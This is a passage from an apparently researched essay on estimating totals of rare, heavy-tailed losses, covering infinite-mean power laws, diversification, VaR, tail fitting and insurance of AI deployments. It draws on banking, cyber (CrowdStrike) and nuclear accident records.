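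Vincent also shows that diversification always raises the chance of exceeding sufficiently small thresholds, even for ordinary losses, because someone with a share in many risks suffers small losses more often. When losses have finite means, diversification compensates for this by lowering the chance of exceeding some higher thresholds. In the reversal, it doesn't lower the chance of exceeding any threshold.

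Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, study losses that accumulate over time, such as an insurer's claims. For a broad class of loss processes, they find the exact condition under which sharing is harmful over every time horizon. If Pareto losses arrive at random at a steady rate, the condition holds exactly when α is 1 or less. In that case, sharing a fixed exposure across independent copies of the process can raise the chance of ruin.

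Liu and Mao show that whether sharing is always harmful depends on the smaller losses as well as the extreme ones, so two processes with the same pattern of extreme losses can differ. They also construct a process in which the reversal fails over a short period but holds over all sufficiently long ones. Knowing only that α is below 1 is therefore not enough to be sure that the full theorem applies.

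Côté and Wang (2026) interpret the reversal differently in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*. Economists often define risk as spread around the mean and compare risks using a relation called the convex order. Côté and Wang prove that perfectly dependent losses remain riskier than independent ones by this measure, even when the mean is infinite. But a loss can deviate from an infinite mean only by being smaller, so more deviation becomes desirable. The portfolio that the convex order ranks as riskier can therefore be less likely to exceed any given threshold.

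This explains the paradox, but the danger remains. Côté and Wang accept that most people would probably rank losses by how likely they are to exceed each threshold, and that the convex order may not capture what people mean by risk in these cases. A company choosing between two portfolios would therefore still have reason to follow the original theorem.

### Real losses are bounded

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post about insurance, self-driving cars and AI safety, describes a fire insurer with $2.5 million in monthly revenue. The insurer sees claims of about $5 million once a year and $25 million once a decade, with larger claims following a power law. The post concludes that the company's expected loss is infinite and would remain so even if the common fires were prevented. It drew the obvious objection that nothing real can cost an infinite amount.

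A commenter replied that the insurer could not lose more than the total value of the buildings it covers, perhaps $10 billion, so its expected loss must be finite. The post's author largely agreed, except for existential risk. The author wrote that the difficulty usually comes from many unrelated rare failures, each with a bounded loss.

The example has another flaw. If claims of N million dollars occur every N^1.5 months, as the post stipulates, then α is 1.5 and the mean is finite even without a cap. With a minimum of $1 million, expected claims are $3 million a month. Preventing every fire that costs up to $25 million would remove 80% of this cost. At α = 1.1, it would remove only about 28%. At α = 0.5 with a cap of $10 billion, it would remove 2%, but claims above $25 million would occur every five months, instead of every ten years as at α = 1.5.

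So the post's warning about fixing problems as they appear, which is how developers often improve AI systems, is right for some tails and wrong for others, and having a cap does not determine which. At α = 0.5, the cap makes the expected loss finite, but almost all of that loss still comes from fires much larger than those the company has learned to prevent.

The same is true of the expected total. Take a Pareto loss with α = 0.8 and a minimum of 1, and count any loss above a cap H as H. The area under the curve up to H gives a mean of

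5H^0.2 − 4.

This is finite for every H, so the commenter is right that the sum exists. But it keeps growing as the cap rises.

| Cap H | Mean if α = 0.8 | Mean if α = 1 | Mean if α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 75 | 14.8 | 8.5 |
| 1 billion | 311 | 21.7 | 9.7 |
| 1 trillion | 1,252 | 28.6 | 10.4 |

Getting the cap wrong by a factor of a thousand changes the expected loss by less than 15% at α = 1.1, but by a factor of about four at α = 0.8. The bounded-loss reply therefore works well for some losses, including a few with an infinite mean. In the earlier example, the expected duration of a fault is 6.5 days if the operator retires every faulty agent after a year, and only 8.8 days if it waits ten years.

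Loss records help little in choosing the cap. At α = 0.8, only about 1 incident in 63,000 exceeds 1 million. A record of 500 incidents has a 99% chance of containing none that large, in which case it would look the same whether the cap was a million or a trillion.

Chen and Wang accept that the amount of money in the world is finite, but they defend infinite-mean models, arguing that these often fit the data better. They also warn that imposing a bound can give "varying or even misleading results". The table shows such variation at α = 0.8. Their argument doesn't show, or need to show, that anyone's expected loss is truly infinite. When a fitted model has an infinite mean, the answer will depend on an assumption about losses larger than any in the data.

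Capping losses restores the usual benefit of diversification only near the top of the range. Chen, Hu and colleagues show that the reversal can't hold at every threshold once losses have a maximum, because the mean is then finite, but that it still holds over a wide range of thresholds if the maximum is high. Suppose two independent losses have α = 0.8 and a cap of 1 million. Moving from a 90/10 split to equal shares does not lower the chance of exceeding any threshold between 1 and 100,000. Equal shares do reduce the chance of the very worst outcomes. With equal shares, a combined loss above 900,000 requires both losses to be enormous, whereas with a 90/10 split, one loss at the cap is nearly enough.

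Some caps are easy to establish. An insurer can read its maximum payment from the contract. That limit keeps its expected loss finite, and the size of losses above the limit doesn't affect it. With α = 0.8, a minimum loss of $1,000 and a policy limit of $1 million, the insurer expects to pay about $16,000 per incident. If the damage itself could reach $1 trillion, the total expected loss per incident is about $311,000. The insurer bears about 5% of that total and can price its share without an accurate estimate of the rest.

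When adding up losses for society as a whole, no contract sets a limit, so the analyst has to choose one. For deaths, the natural limit is the world's population of about 8 billion, though counting the loss of future generations would make it much higher. For money, the analyst might use the value of one company, one industry or the whole world economy. If α is well below 1, the choice of limit can change the expected total more than all the incidents on record.

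## Methods for aggregating rare large losses

Insurers and banks have standard methods for estimating totals that a few large losses may dominate. They model how many losses occur in a year and how large each one is, then combine the two into a probability distribution for the annual total. A computer can do the combining almost exactly from the inputs. The inputs that are hard to estimate are the shape of the tail beyond the largest recorded loss and the tendency of losses to occur together.

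### The compound model

In a compound model, the annual total is

Z = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N,

where N is the random number of losses in the year and each X is the random size of one loss. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, reviews the version that banks use for losses from events such as fraud and system failures. It assumes that the sizes all follow one distribution and are independent of each other and of N. Then

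E[Z] = E[N] E[X],

Var[Z] = E[N] Var[X] + Var[N] E[X]².

The usual starting point for N is a Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive independently at a steady average rate λ. Its mean and variance both equal λ, so the total has mean λE[X] and variance λE[X²].

Suppose a company's AI deployments cause an average of 10 losses a year, and the sizes follow a Pareto distribution (the power law of the previous section) with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $1 million. The average loss is $3 million, so the expected annual total is $30 million. The variance is infinite, as for any Pareto distribution with α of 2 or less. Capping each loss makes the variance finite but dependent on the cap. The standard deviation of the annual total is about $63 million with a cap of $10 billion and about $200 million with a cap of $1 trillion, although the expected total is about $30 million in both cases.

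An insurer therefore can't set its reserve for this company at the mean plus a few standard deviations. That rule works badly even when the variance is finite. One of Shevchenko's examples has 100 losses a year from a lognormal distribution, with a mean total of 739 and a standard deviation of 546. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation puts the 1-in-1,000-year total at about 2,430, but the true figure is about 5,850.

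### Computing the full distribution

Simulation is the simplest way to get the whole distribution of the total. The computer randomly draws how many losses occur in a year, draws a size for each, adds up the sizes, and repeats this for many simulated years. Shevchenko recommends at least 100,000 simulated years for estimating a 1-in-1,000-year total. For the example company, about 100 of those years would exceed that total, and the typical error in the estimate would be about $30 million.

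Panjer recursion avoids random error by rounding losses to a fixed unit, such as $1 million, and calculating the probability of each possible total in turn. Let f_j be the probability that one loss is j units and h_n the probability that the annual total is n units. For a Poisson number of losses,

h_n = (λ/n) × (1·f₁·h_{n−1} + 2·f₂·h_{n−2} + … + n·f_n·h₀),

starting from h₀ = e^−λ. The company has a 1-in-22,000 chance of a year with no losses. About 46% of its losses round to $1 million, so the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 4,800 that the year's total is $1 million. That result and the previous one then give about 1 in 1,700 for $2 million, and so on upwards.

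Working out each total directly would take a number of operations proportional to n³, while the recursion takes n² and a third method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n. With heavy tails, the transform can be inaccurate because any probability beyond the largest total in the calculation is wrongly added to the small totals. Shevchenko describes a standard correction, which shrinks the tail before the calculation and restores it afterwards. In the lognormal example, the corrected transform took 0.17 seconds on an ordinary laptop and the recursion took 5.76 seconds. Shevchenko estimates that simulation would take several days to match their accuracy. Tests of *GEMAct* (2023), a Python package for insurance modelling, also found the transform and the recursion similarly accurate and the transform much faster.

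### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

The Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that the total exceeds only with a stated small probability, such as 1 in 1,000 per year. Because one loss usually causes an extreme total, there is a shortcut for heavy tails called the single-loss approximation. The analyst finds the size x that a single loss exceeds, on average, once in 1,000 years. For the company,

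10 × x^−1.5 = 1/1,000,

so x is 10,000^(2/3), or about 464, and the VaR is about $464 million. This leaves out the ordinary losses that occur in the same year. They add about $30 million, and a fuller calculation gives $494 million.

*Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) concludes from this approximation that, for most heavy-tailed losses, estimating the extreme percentiles of a single loss is usually enough. The approximation uses only the average number of losses, so it hardly matters whether incidents arrive steadily or in clusters, provided their sizes remain independent. The VaR also grows more slowly than the expected total. If the company doubles its deployments and has 20 losses a year, its expected total doubles to $60 million, but its VaR rises by 59%, to $737 million.

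The expected shortfall is the average of the losses at or above the VaR. Pareto losses above any level v also follow a Pareto distribution, with a minimum of v and the same α, so their mean is αv/(α − 1). With α = 1.5, this is three times v, and the company's expected shortfall is about $1.4 billion.

Two loss distributions can have the same VaR but very different tails. If a contract limited each of the company's losses to $500 million, the single-loss VaR would still be $464 million and the expected total would fall only to $29 million. But the expected shortfall would drop from $1.4 billion to about $500 million.

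VaR and expected shortfall are nearly equal when no single loss can be large. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) applies a compound model to the computing costs of a company that sells AI subscriptions with usage caps. For 10,000 simulated users with an expected total cost of $300,000 per billing period, the 1-in-100 VaR is $309,000 and the expected shortfall is $310,000. The example covers a provider's costs rather than harms, and providers can enforce a cap on few kinds of harm.

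Simulation estimates expected shortfall much less accurately than VaR when the tail is heavy. In the company's case, the error in expected shortfall shrinks only with the cube root of the number of simulated years, so halving the error takes eight times as many years.

### Adding up separate figures

Expected losses can be added across companies, but VaRs cannot. Suppose ten companies have independent losses, each with the same distribution as in the example. In this case, adding their separate VaRs gives $4.6 billion, which overstates the VaR of their combined losses, about $2.2 billion.

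In other cases, the sum of the separate VaRs understates the VaR of the total. In the earlier example, each of 10,000 independent deployments had a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing $1 million. Each one's 1-in-1,000 VaR is zero because a loss is rarer than that, so a regulator who approved every system with a VaR of zero would approve all 10,000. The separate VaRs add up to zero, but the VaR of the total is $5 million, even though the losses in this example are not heavy-tailed.

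*Theoretical Sensitivity Analysis for Quantitative Operational Risk Management* (Kato, 2011) found that adding a loss with a much thinner tail to a heavy-tailed one raises the VaR at extreme levels by roughly the expected value of the added loss. The thousand refund agents from the first example have an expected total loss of $200,000 and a 1-in-1,000 VaR of about $350,000. Adding them to the example company would raise its VaR by only about $200,000.

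If the mean losses are finite, the combined expected shortfall is no larger than the sum of the deployments' separate expected shortfalls. In the worst 1 in 1,000 years for the combined total, a deployment's average loss can't exceed its average in its own worst 1 in 1,000 years. Adding this inequality over all the deployments gives the bound.

Each of the 10,000 deployments has a loss in a tenth of its worst 0.1% of years, so each has an expected shortfall of $100,000 and the sum is $1 billion. (Because the VaR is zero, the average must be taken over exactly the worst 0.1% of years, not over every year with a loss of zero or more.) The sum equals the expected shortfall of the total if all the deployments share one fault, and is about 175 times the $5.7 million for independent failures. It is an upper bound however the losses depend on one another, but it can be far too high to use as an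 estimate.

### Fitting a tail to data

Shevchenko's methods take the distribution of losses as known, and he warns that uncertainty about it can have a large effect when severe losses are rare. To estimate the tail from a record, analysts usually choose a high threshold u, keep only the losses above it, and fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. For a loss that exceeds u, the chance that it does so by more than y is

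(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ sets the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is positive, it equals 1/α. This form is justified because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest observations, shows that the excesses approach it as the threshold rises, for a very wide range of distributions. Multiplying by the share of losses above u extends the estimate to losses far larger than any in the record.

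Ten years of the company's losses would provide about 100 data points. A threshold of $5 million would leave about nine, and a threshold of $10 million only three. If the analyst assumes a pure power law above the threshold, the standard estimate of α from k losses is

α = k / (ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)),

with a standard error of about α/√k. With nine losses and an estimate of 1.5, the standard error is 0.5. One standard error in either direction covers values from 1 to 2. The 1-in-1,000-year loss is about $150 million if α is 2 and $4.5 billion if α is 1, when the expected total is infinite as well.

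One data point can change the result by a similar amount. Suppose the nine losses give α = 1.5. If the largest loss had been ten times larger, the estimate of α would fall to 1.08, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss would rise from about $470 million to $2.7 billion. The expected annual cost of losses above the threshold would rise from $13.5 million to $58 million. Fitting β as well as ξ makes the estimate more flexible, but both have to be estimated from the same nine losses.

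Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the added losses may not follow the same law as the largest ones. Shevchenko's lognormal distribution, for example, has a finite mean and isn't a power law. An analyst who fitted a power law to its losses above a threshold would get a different α for each threshold, even with unlimited data.

| Losses included | Fitted α |
|---|---|
| Largest half | 0.63 |
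| Largest 10% | 1.06 |
| Largest 1% | 1.48 |
| Largest 0.1% | 1.81 |

The first choice implies an infinite mean, and the last implies a finite one by a wide margin. Analysts usually plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a range of thresholds where the estimate is stable. Nine losses would be too few to show such a range.

Recording losses only up to a limit causes a further error. An insurer may know that a claim reached the policy limit but not how large the damage was. Gomes simulated lognormal losses capped at a limit and fitted a distribution as if the capped values were the full losses. With 20% of the values at the limit, the fit understated one parameter by 18% and the other by 24%. Together, these errors reduced the estimate of the loss exceeded by 1 event in 1,000 to about a quarter of its true size. A method that treats the capped values as lower bounds recovered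 both parameters to within 1%.

### The shadow mean

A fitted tail can have an infinite mean even though the loss has a known maximum. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb met this problem in their study of deaths in wars, which the world's population limits. They call their solution the "shadow mean". It replaces each loss y, with minimum L and cap H, by

z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L)).

The transformation hardly changes losses far below the cap but stretches those near it without limit. If the cap is $1 trillion, a $10 billion loss becomes $10.05 billion, a $500 billion loss becomes about $693 billion, and a loss at the cap becomes infinite. The analyst fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched losses, which have no maximum, then reverses the transformation and calculates the mean of the original losses, which is always finite.

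With α = 0.8, a minimum of $1 million and a cap of $1 trillion, the shadow mean is about $69 million per loss. The average in most loss records would be much lower. Cirillo and Taleb likewise found that the shadow mean of war deaths was much larger than the average in the historical record.

The method improves on the recorded average, but it needs reliable values for the cap and α. Lowering the cap to $100 billion reduces the shadow mean to $42 million. The transformation leaves losses far below both caps almost unchanged, so it cannot help an analyst choose between them.

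### Common shocks, copulas and scenarios

A common-shock model splits each company's losses into those from events that affect it alone and those from events that affect every company. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) uses a version in which each shared event has a random size and each member loses a fixed multiple of that size, which reflects the member's exposure.

Suppose each of the ten companies still averages 10 losses a year, but one of those comes from a shared event that costs all ten the same amount. The table compares this case with one where all losses are independent and one where all are shared. The figures for bad years use the single-loss approximation.

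| | Independent | One loss in ten shared | All losses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual total | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| 1-in-1,000-year VaR | $2.2 billion | $2.5 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Expected shortfall | $6.5 billion | $7.4 billion | $13.9 billion |

In the last column, both measures equal the sum of the separate companies' figures. The model is easy to interpret, but it requires the rate of shared events as an input, and that rate may not be constant. Nagaraj and Lee point out that the chance of a bad update doesn't depend on how many agents rely on it, while an attacker chooses targets. If the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents and the cost of the attack does not, adding agents makes a shared loss more likely.

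A copula is a joint distribution of percentiles that describes how losses depend on each other without modeling the cause. To simulate losses, an analyst draws a set of linked percentiles, one per deployment, and converts each into a loss using that deployment's own distribution. The analyst can therefore choose the individual distributions first and the dependence afterwards.

The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) defines upper tail dependence as the chance that one loss exceeds a given percentile when another does, in the limit as the percentile approaches 100. With a Gaussian copula, which is based on the normal distribution, this limit is zero unless the correlation is perfect. At a correlation of 0.5, if one deployment has a 1-in-1,000 loss, the other has one about 5% of the time, and this probability keeps falling for rarer losses.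 A t copula has heavier joint tails. With the same correlation and 3 degrees of freedom, the probability levels off at about 31%. Data from ordinary years would provide little evidence about which copula was right.

The third tool is the catastrophe scenario, in which analysts describe a specific event, such as the failure of a major model provider, and estimate its total cost and yearly probability. They can add it to the compound model as another source of loss. If the example company faced a scenario with a 1-in-500 yearly chance of costing $2 billion, its expected total would rise from $30 million to $34 million, but its VaR would rise from $464 million to about $2 billion. If the chance were 1 in 2,000, the expected total would be $31 million and the VaR about $737 million. The scenario's probability may matter more to the VaR than all the recorded losses, even when it barely changes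 the expected total.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for AI scenarios like those insurers already have for cyberattacks. Each would define the event, trace how losses spread between policies, and estimate the probable maximum loss and the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss.

### Applying the methods to AI

The same report proposes a pricing formula for insuring AI agents. The formula multiplies severity, probability and exposure to get the expected loss, then adjusts for the system's design and sector. It then applies a loading for accumulation risk, the risk that one event causes losses under many policies, and divides the result by 1 minus the profit margin. Until claims records improve, the report proposes estimating probability from tests in realistic conditions and using adversarial tests to find an upper limit on severity. Adversarial tests can show that a severe failure is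 possible, but they don't establish an upper limit because they may miss worse failures.

The accumulation loading is the least developed part of the formula. The ten companies in the table above have the same expected loss in every column, while the group's expected shortfall more than doubles. To work out the loading, an insurer therefore needs to know what its customers have in common, which it cannot learn by examining one of them. According to the report, nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents rely on the same model providers, cloud companies or software tools.

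*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) sets out a similar approach in five layers: an inventory of what each system may do, an assessment of its safeguards, a library of possible loss events, severity estimates borrowed from comparable claims, and a map of shared dependencies. Zhu would base prices more on permissions, such as the authority to move money, than on a customer's revenue. The framework is qualitative, with no fitted model. Borrowed severity estimates are reasonable where an AI system causes a familiar kind of loss, such as a data breach, but less useful for losses that only autonomous systems could cause.

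Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, runs the calculations for an invented logistics business whose three stages are demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery. Where data on AI are missing, Perrier starts from a "lookalike" distribution for a comparable process, such as older warehouse machinery, and adds a small chance of an extreme failure. He links the stages first with a Gaussian copula and then with a Markov chain, in which the system moves between states such as "operational" and "major failure" with set probabilities. The table gives the 1-in-20 VaR and the expected shortfall, in arbitrary units of cost or time.

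| | VaR | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, AI at every stage | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, AI at every stage | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula model, AI improves the VaR but worsens the expected shortfall, so a manager's decision could depend on which measure they use. In the Markov model, AI worsens both. Perrier assumed the rare extreme failures, so the results are not evidence that AI has a heavier tail. His Gaussian copula also makes extreme failures at different stages unlikely to coincide. The models are useful for comparing assumptions, which he suggests updating as real data arrive.

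Such data are scarce for every input. On severity, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that public incident databases rarely if ever include exact dollar costs. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 14 insurance products and endorsements that expressly cover AI. None had a published loss-development triangle, the table actuaries use to track how each year's claims grow until they are settled. Without one, an actuary cannot tell whether a small early total means that losses are low or that claims are slow to develop.

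Estimating how often losses occur requires a count of deployments or actions to divide by, and company revenue is a crude substitute for that count. For dependence between losses, Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and call calibration to real deployments the central open problem. Leung and colleagues identify a related obstacle to catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a measurable event occurs. The event, such as a provider's outage or withdrawal of a model, may not match the losses that insurers suffer.

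Collecting more claims would help only if insurers could tell which ones AI caused. Zhu therefore recommends recording AI-specific causes from the first claim, with separate categories for events such as manipulated instructions, mistaken autonomous decisions and failures of a shared provider. If insurers file these claims under general cyber or professional liability, they may never be able to separate them.

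## What loss records from banking, cybersecurity and nuclear power show

Banking, cybersecurity and nuclear power have longer records of rare large losses than AI does, and researchers in all three fields have tried to estimate the tail from those records. Many of their estimates of α are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. Researchers disagree about whether to believe that result, and bank regulators eventually stopped relying on such estimates to set capital requirements.

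### Operational losses at banks

Operational risk is a bank's risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It covers fraud, computer failures and legal penalties. In 2002, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, began collecting records of such losses from 89 banks. The records covered more than 47,000 losses in eight business lines. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), Marco Moscadelli used the threshold method to fit a tail to the largest losses in each line. Chen and Wang report that his estimates of α ranged from 0.7 to 1.2. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, two of them by a statistically significant margin.

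A bank with several business lines would like to hold less capital than the lines would need separately, since they are unlikely to have their worst years together. Whether this is safe depends on where α lies in Moscadelli's range. For eight independent lines of equal size, the VaR of the total is about 0.7 times the sum of the separate VaRs when α = 1.2, but about 2.4 times the sum when α = 0.7. *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk* (Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin, 2006) drew attention to this diversification problem and to the wider consequences of infinite-mean models for risk management.

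At the time, regulators were starting to let large banks use their own models to set their operational-risk capital. The capital had to cover the annual loss that a bank would exceed only once in 1,000 years, and many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data. A 15-year record has a 1.5% chance of containing a year that bad.

In *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014) fitted a lognormal distribution to one category of losses at a US bank. This distribution has one parameter for the typical size of a loss and another for the heaviness of the tail. A lower typical size with a heavier tail fitted the data about as well as a higher typical size with a lighter tail. Three such combinations, which were statistically indistinguishable, implied that the bank needed capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion. The estimates varied this much even though a lognormal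 distribution always has a finite mean.

Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, compared several methods on data from seven US institutions, each with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. They counted a capital figure as realistic if it was less than 3% of assets. The threshold method fitted most of the institutions' data reasonably well, but it gave a realistic figure for only two of the seven. Some distributions that fitted the data implied capital greater than the institution's total assets. The g-and-h, a flexible four-parameter distribution, gave realistic figures for all seven, with a median of 0.79% of assets.

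Dutta and Perry concluded that operational risk can be modelled after all. Their result shows that a poor choice of distribution can produce absurd estimates. But calling a capital figure realistic requires a judgment about how large losses can get, which is what the model was supposed to estimate. A few years later, fines that followed the financial crisis exceeded what some banks had set aside.

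### Why regulators gave up on banks' models

Few banks have had enough large losses to estimate the tail of their loss distribution, so they also use other banks' data. Ames and colleagues describe a consortium of 65 firms that had pooled about 350,000 losses above €20,000. To protect its members, the consortium removed almost every detail of each loss except its region, business line and type. This left banks with too little information to show that a loss was irrelevant to them. Fines that other banks paid for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could therefore drive the capital requirement of a bank that had never helped to set the rate.

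Refitting a model after a large loss tended to raise a bank's capital requirement, even if the bank had since fixed the weakness that caused the loss. US regulators were reluctant to let banks offset the increase with their own judgments that their controls had improved, because banks could use such judgments to lower their capital.

In March 2016, the Basel Committee (2016) proposed withdrawing banks' own models for operational risk. It called this kind of modelling "unduly complex" and said that results varied too much between banks and left some with too little capital. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) added that the wide range of modelling practices had eroded confidence in capital ratios. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision, noting that internal models had trouble predicting losses such as fines for misconduct. It also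 warned that banks have an incentive to produce low estimates when their own models determine their capital. The same problem would apply to AI developers who estimated their own expected harm.

According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), the replacement starts from a measure of the bank's income and adjusts it using 15 times the bank's average annual losses over the past ten years. It does not involve fitting a tail. A single $1 billion loss adds $1.5 billion to the loss figure for ten years, then drops out. US agencies proposed their own standardised requirements in March 2026, and Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the agencies wanted to avoid the uncertainty and volatility of the current models.

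Ames and colleagues had suggested keeping the models but having regulators choose the shape of the tail, while each bank used its own data to set the scale. They also proposed calculating the loss exceeded once in 20 years, which is easier to estimate, and multiplying it to estimate the loss exceeded once in 1,000 years. For a power law, the multiplier should be about 26 if α is 1.2 and about 267 if α is 0.7, so a regulator who picked a multiplier would in effect be choosing α.

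The Basel decision is strong evidence that different analysts could not produce consistent estimates from this kind of data. It is weaker evidence about whether the expected total was worth estimating for other purposes. A capital rule has to produce comparable results across banks and be hard to manipulate, but a bank deciding where to spend money on fraud prevention can use a rougher figure.

### Cyber losses and the CrowdStrike outage

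Studies of data breaches disagree about the tail. Maillart and Sornette (*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, 2010) counted the personal records exposed in each publicly reported breach and estimated α at about 0.7. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (*Hype and Heavy Tails*, 2016) found that a lognormal distribution described breach sizes, which would make the mean finite. These results conflict less than they seem to, because an analyst who fitted a power law to the lognormal example in the previous section would have estimated α at anything from 0.63 to 1.81, depending on the threshold.

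The number of records is also an imperfect measure of harm. A breach of 100 million records probably does not cost 100 times as much as a breach of 1 million, since some costs, such as the investigation, are partly fixed. If α is 0.7 for records and cost grows with the number of records raised to the power 0.6, α for cost is 0.7/0.6, or about 1.17. The mean cost would then be finite even though the mean number of records would be infinite.

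Studies that measured cyber losses in money still found very heavy tails. Chen and Wang cite Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020) for α between 0.6 and 0.7. Eling and Wirfs took their losses from a database of publicly reported operational losses. Ames and colleagues warn that such databases are far from complete and that larger, more notorious losses are more likely to become public.

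Loss records usually list each organisation's losses separately, which can hide a common cause. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software, disrupting networks at hundreds of US hospitals. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. Delta Air Lines said the outage cost it about $500 million.

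A database of company losses might record this outage as hundreds or thousands of separate entries, none above $500 million. Adding the entries would give the right total for that year, but an analyst who fitted a tail to them would underestimate the chance of another $5.4 billion loss, because no single entry would be that large. Treating the entries as independent would make the underestimate worse, because the model would then imply that so many companies almost never lose money on the same day.

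CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update within 90 minutes, so it reached only computers that were online during that time. Repairs took much longer because staff had to restart many machines by hand. The total loss therefore depended on how fast the fault spread, how soon someone stopped it and how hard it was to undo. None of these can be estimated from a list of past losses at individual companies.

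### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear power comes closest to a direct test of adding up risk site by site. Engineers assess a plant by listing the ways it could fail and assigning each a probability and an amount of damage. Adding the results over all plants should give the industry's expected damage, which can be compared with the damage from actual accidents.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) lists 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014. It converts all harm to 2013 dollars and counts each death as $6 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total damage. For the 59 accidents since 1980 that cost more than $20 million, Wheatley and colleagues estimated α at 0.5 to 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.07. If these losses follow a power law, sampling error alone cannot plausibly explain an estimate below 1.

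*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) infers an even heavier tail, with α = 0.4, from Fukushima's share of the damage, using the rule of thumb that the largest loss makes up about 1 − α of the total. But this rule is rough. Under the original estimate of α = 0.55, the largest of many Pareto losses makes up about 58% of the total on average, which is close to Fukushima's share.

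The evidence of an unusual tail is better for the amounts of radiation released. The four largest releases, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were all far larger than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that, beyond a certain point, an accident runs out of control. The evidence is weaker for damage in dollars, where the same kind of test gave p-values of about 0.1. If runaway accidents have their own cause, we could learn little about them from even a complete and accurate record of small accidents.

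Wheatley and colleagues combined a rate of about one nuclear accident a year with several versions of the tail of the damage distribution. Depending on the version, the annual damage exceeded on average once in 100 years ranged from $54 billion to $332 billion. With no limit on damage, the expected annual total was infinite. They put the expected total at about $1.5 billion a year if no accident could be worse than Fukushima, which did roughly $166 billion of damage, and at about $5.5 billion if an accident could be ten times worse. (With α = 0.55, their formula gives about $1.4 billion and $4.0 billion.) They saw no sign in the data that damage was approaching a maximum.

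Adding smaller accidents to the record also lowered the estimate of α to 0.55. Earlier studies, one of them using 102 accidents, had estimated it at around 0.7. If damage is capped at Fukushima's level, the lower estimate roughly doubles the expected damage per accident, from about $650 million to $1.4 billion.

According to Wheatley and colleagues, almost all statistical studies have found that plant-by-plant assessments greatly underestimate the risk. Specialists in those assessments reply that the method is sound but analysts usually apply it too narrowly, covering only normal operation and faults that begin inside the plant. An earthquake and tsunami set off the Fukushima disaster, so a narrow assessment would have left it out.

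This reply explains the gap but doesn't make the total more reliable. If each of 400 plants has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a major accident from the causes its engineers studied, the sum implies one such accident every 250 years. If floods and earthquakes add another 1 in 10,000 at each plant, the true figure is one every 23 years. Linearity of expectation holds in both cases, but every assessment omitted the same causes, so including more plants does not average out the error.

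Others object that the record cannot give a meaningful probability, because each plant is different and the industry changes its designs after every serious accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that actuaries find stable patterns in many fields where people learn from their mistakes. Their data support both sides. Accidents became less frequent per reactor, and the median damage from accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But the tail became heavier. Better safety may have prevented moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones, although more complete reporting of small accidents could explain part of the fall in the median.

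### Whether the infinite means are real

The estimates from the three fields imply different degrees of sensitivity to the cap.

| Record | Sample and method | Estimated α | Effect on the mean of a cap ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank operational losses | 47,000 losses at 89 banks, threshold method | 0.7 to 1.2 | up to 2 times |
| Records exposed in data breaches | Publicly reported breaches, power law | about 0.7 | 2 times |
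| Cyber losses in money | Loss databases, threshold method | 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Nuclear accidents | 59 accidents since 1980, power law | 0.5 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 3.2 times |

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a bank or a reactor can cause only a finite loss, but they disagree about whether an α below 1 describes real losses up to some distant limit or results from how the data were collected and fitted.

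Selective reporting can by itself produce an estimate of α below 1. If a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to become public, the fitted α will be about 0.3 too low, so a true α of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, would look like 0.9. This bias is a particular concern for cyber losses taken from public sources. It is less likely to explain the results for banks, since Giacometti, Rachev and colleagues adjusted for it in *Heavy-tailed distributional model for operational losses* and still estimated α below 1.

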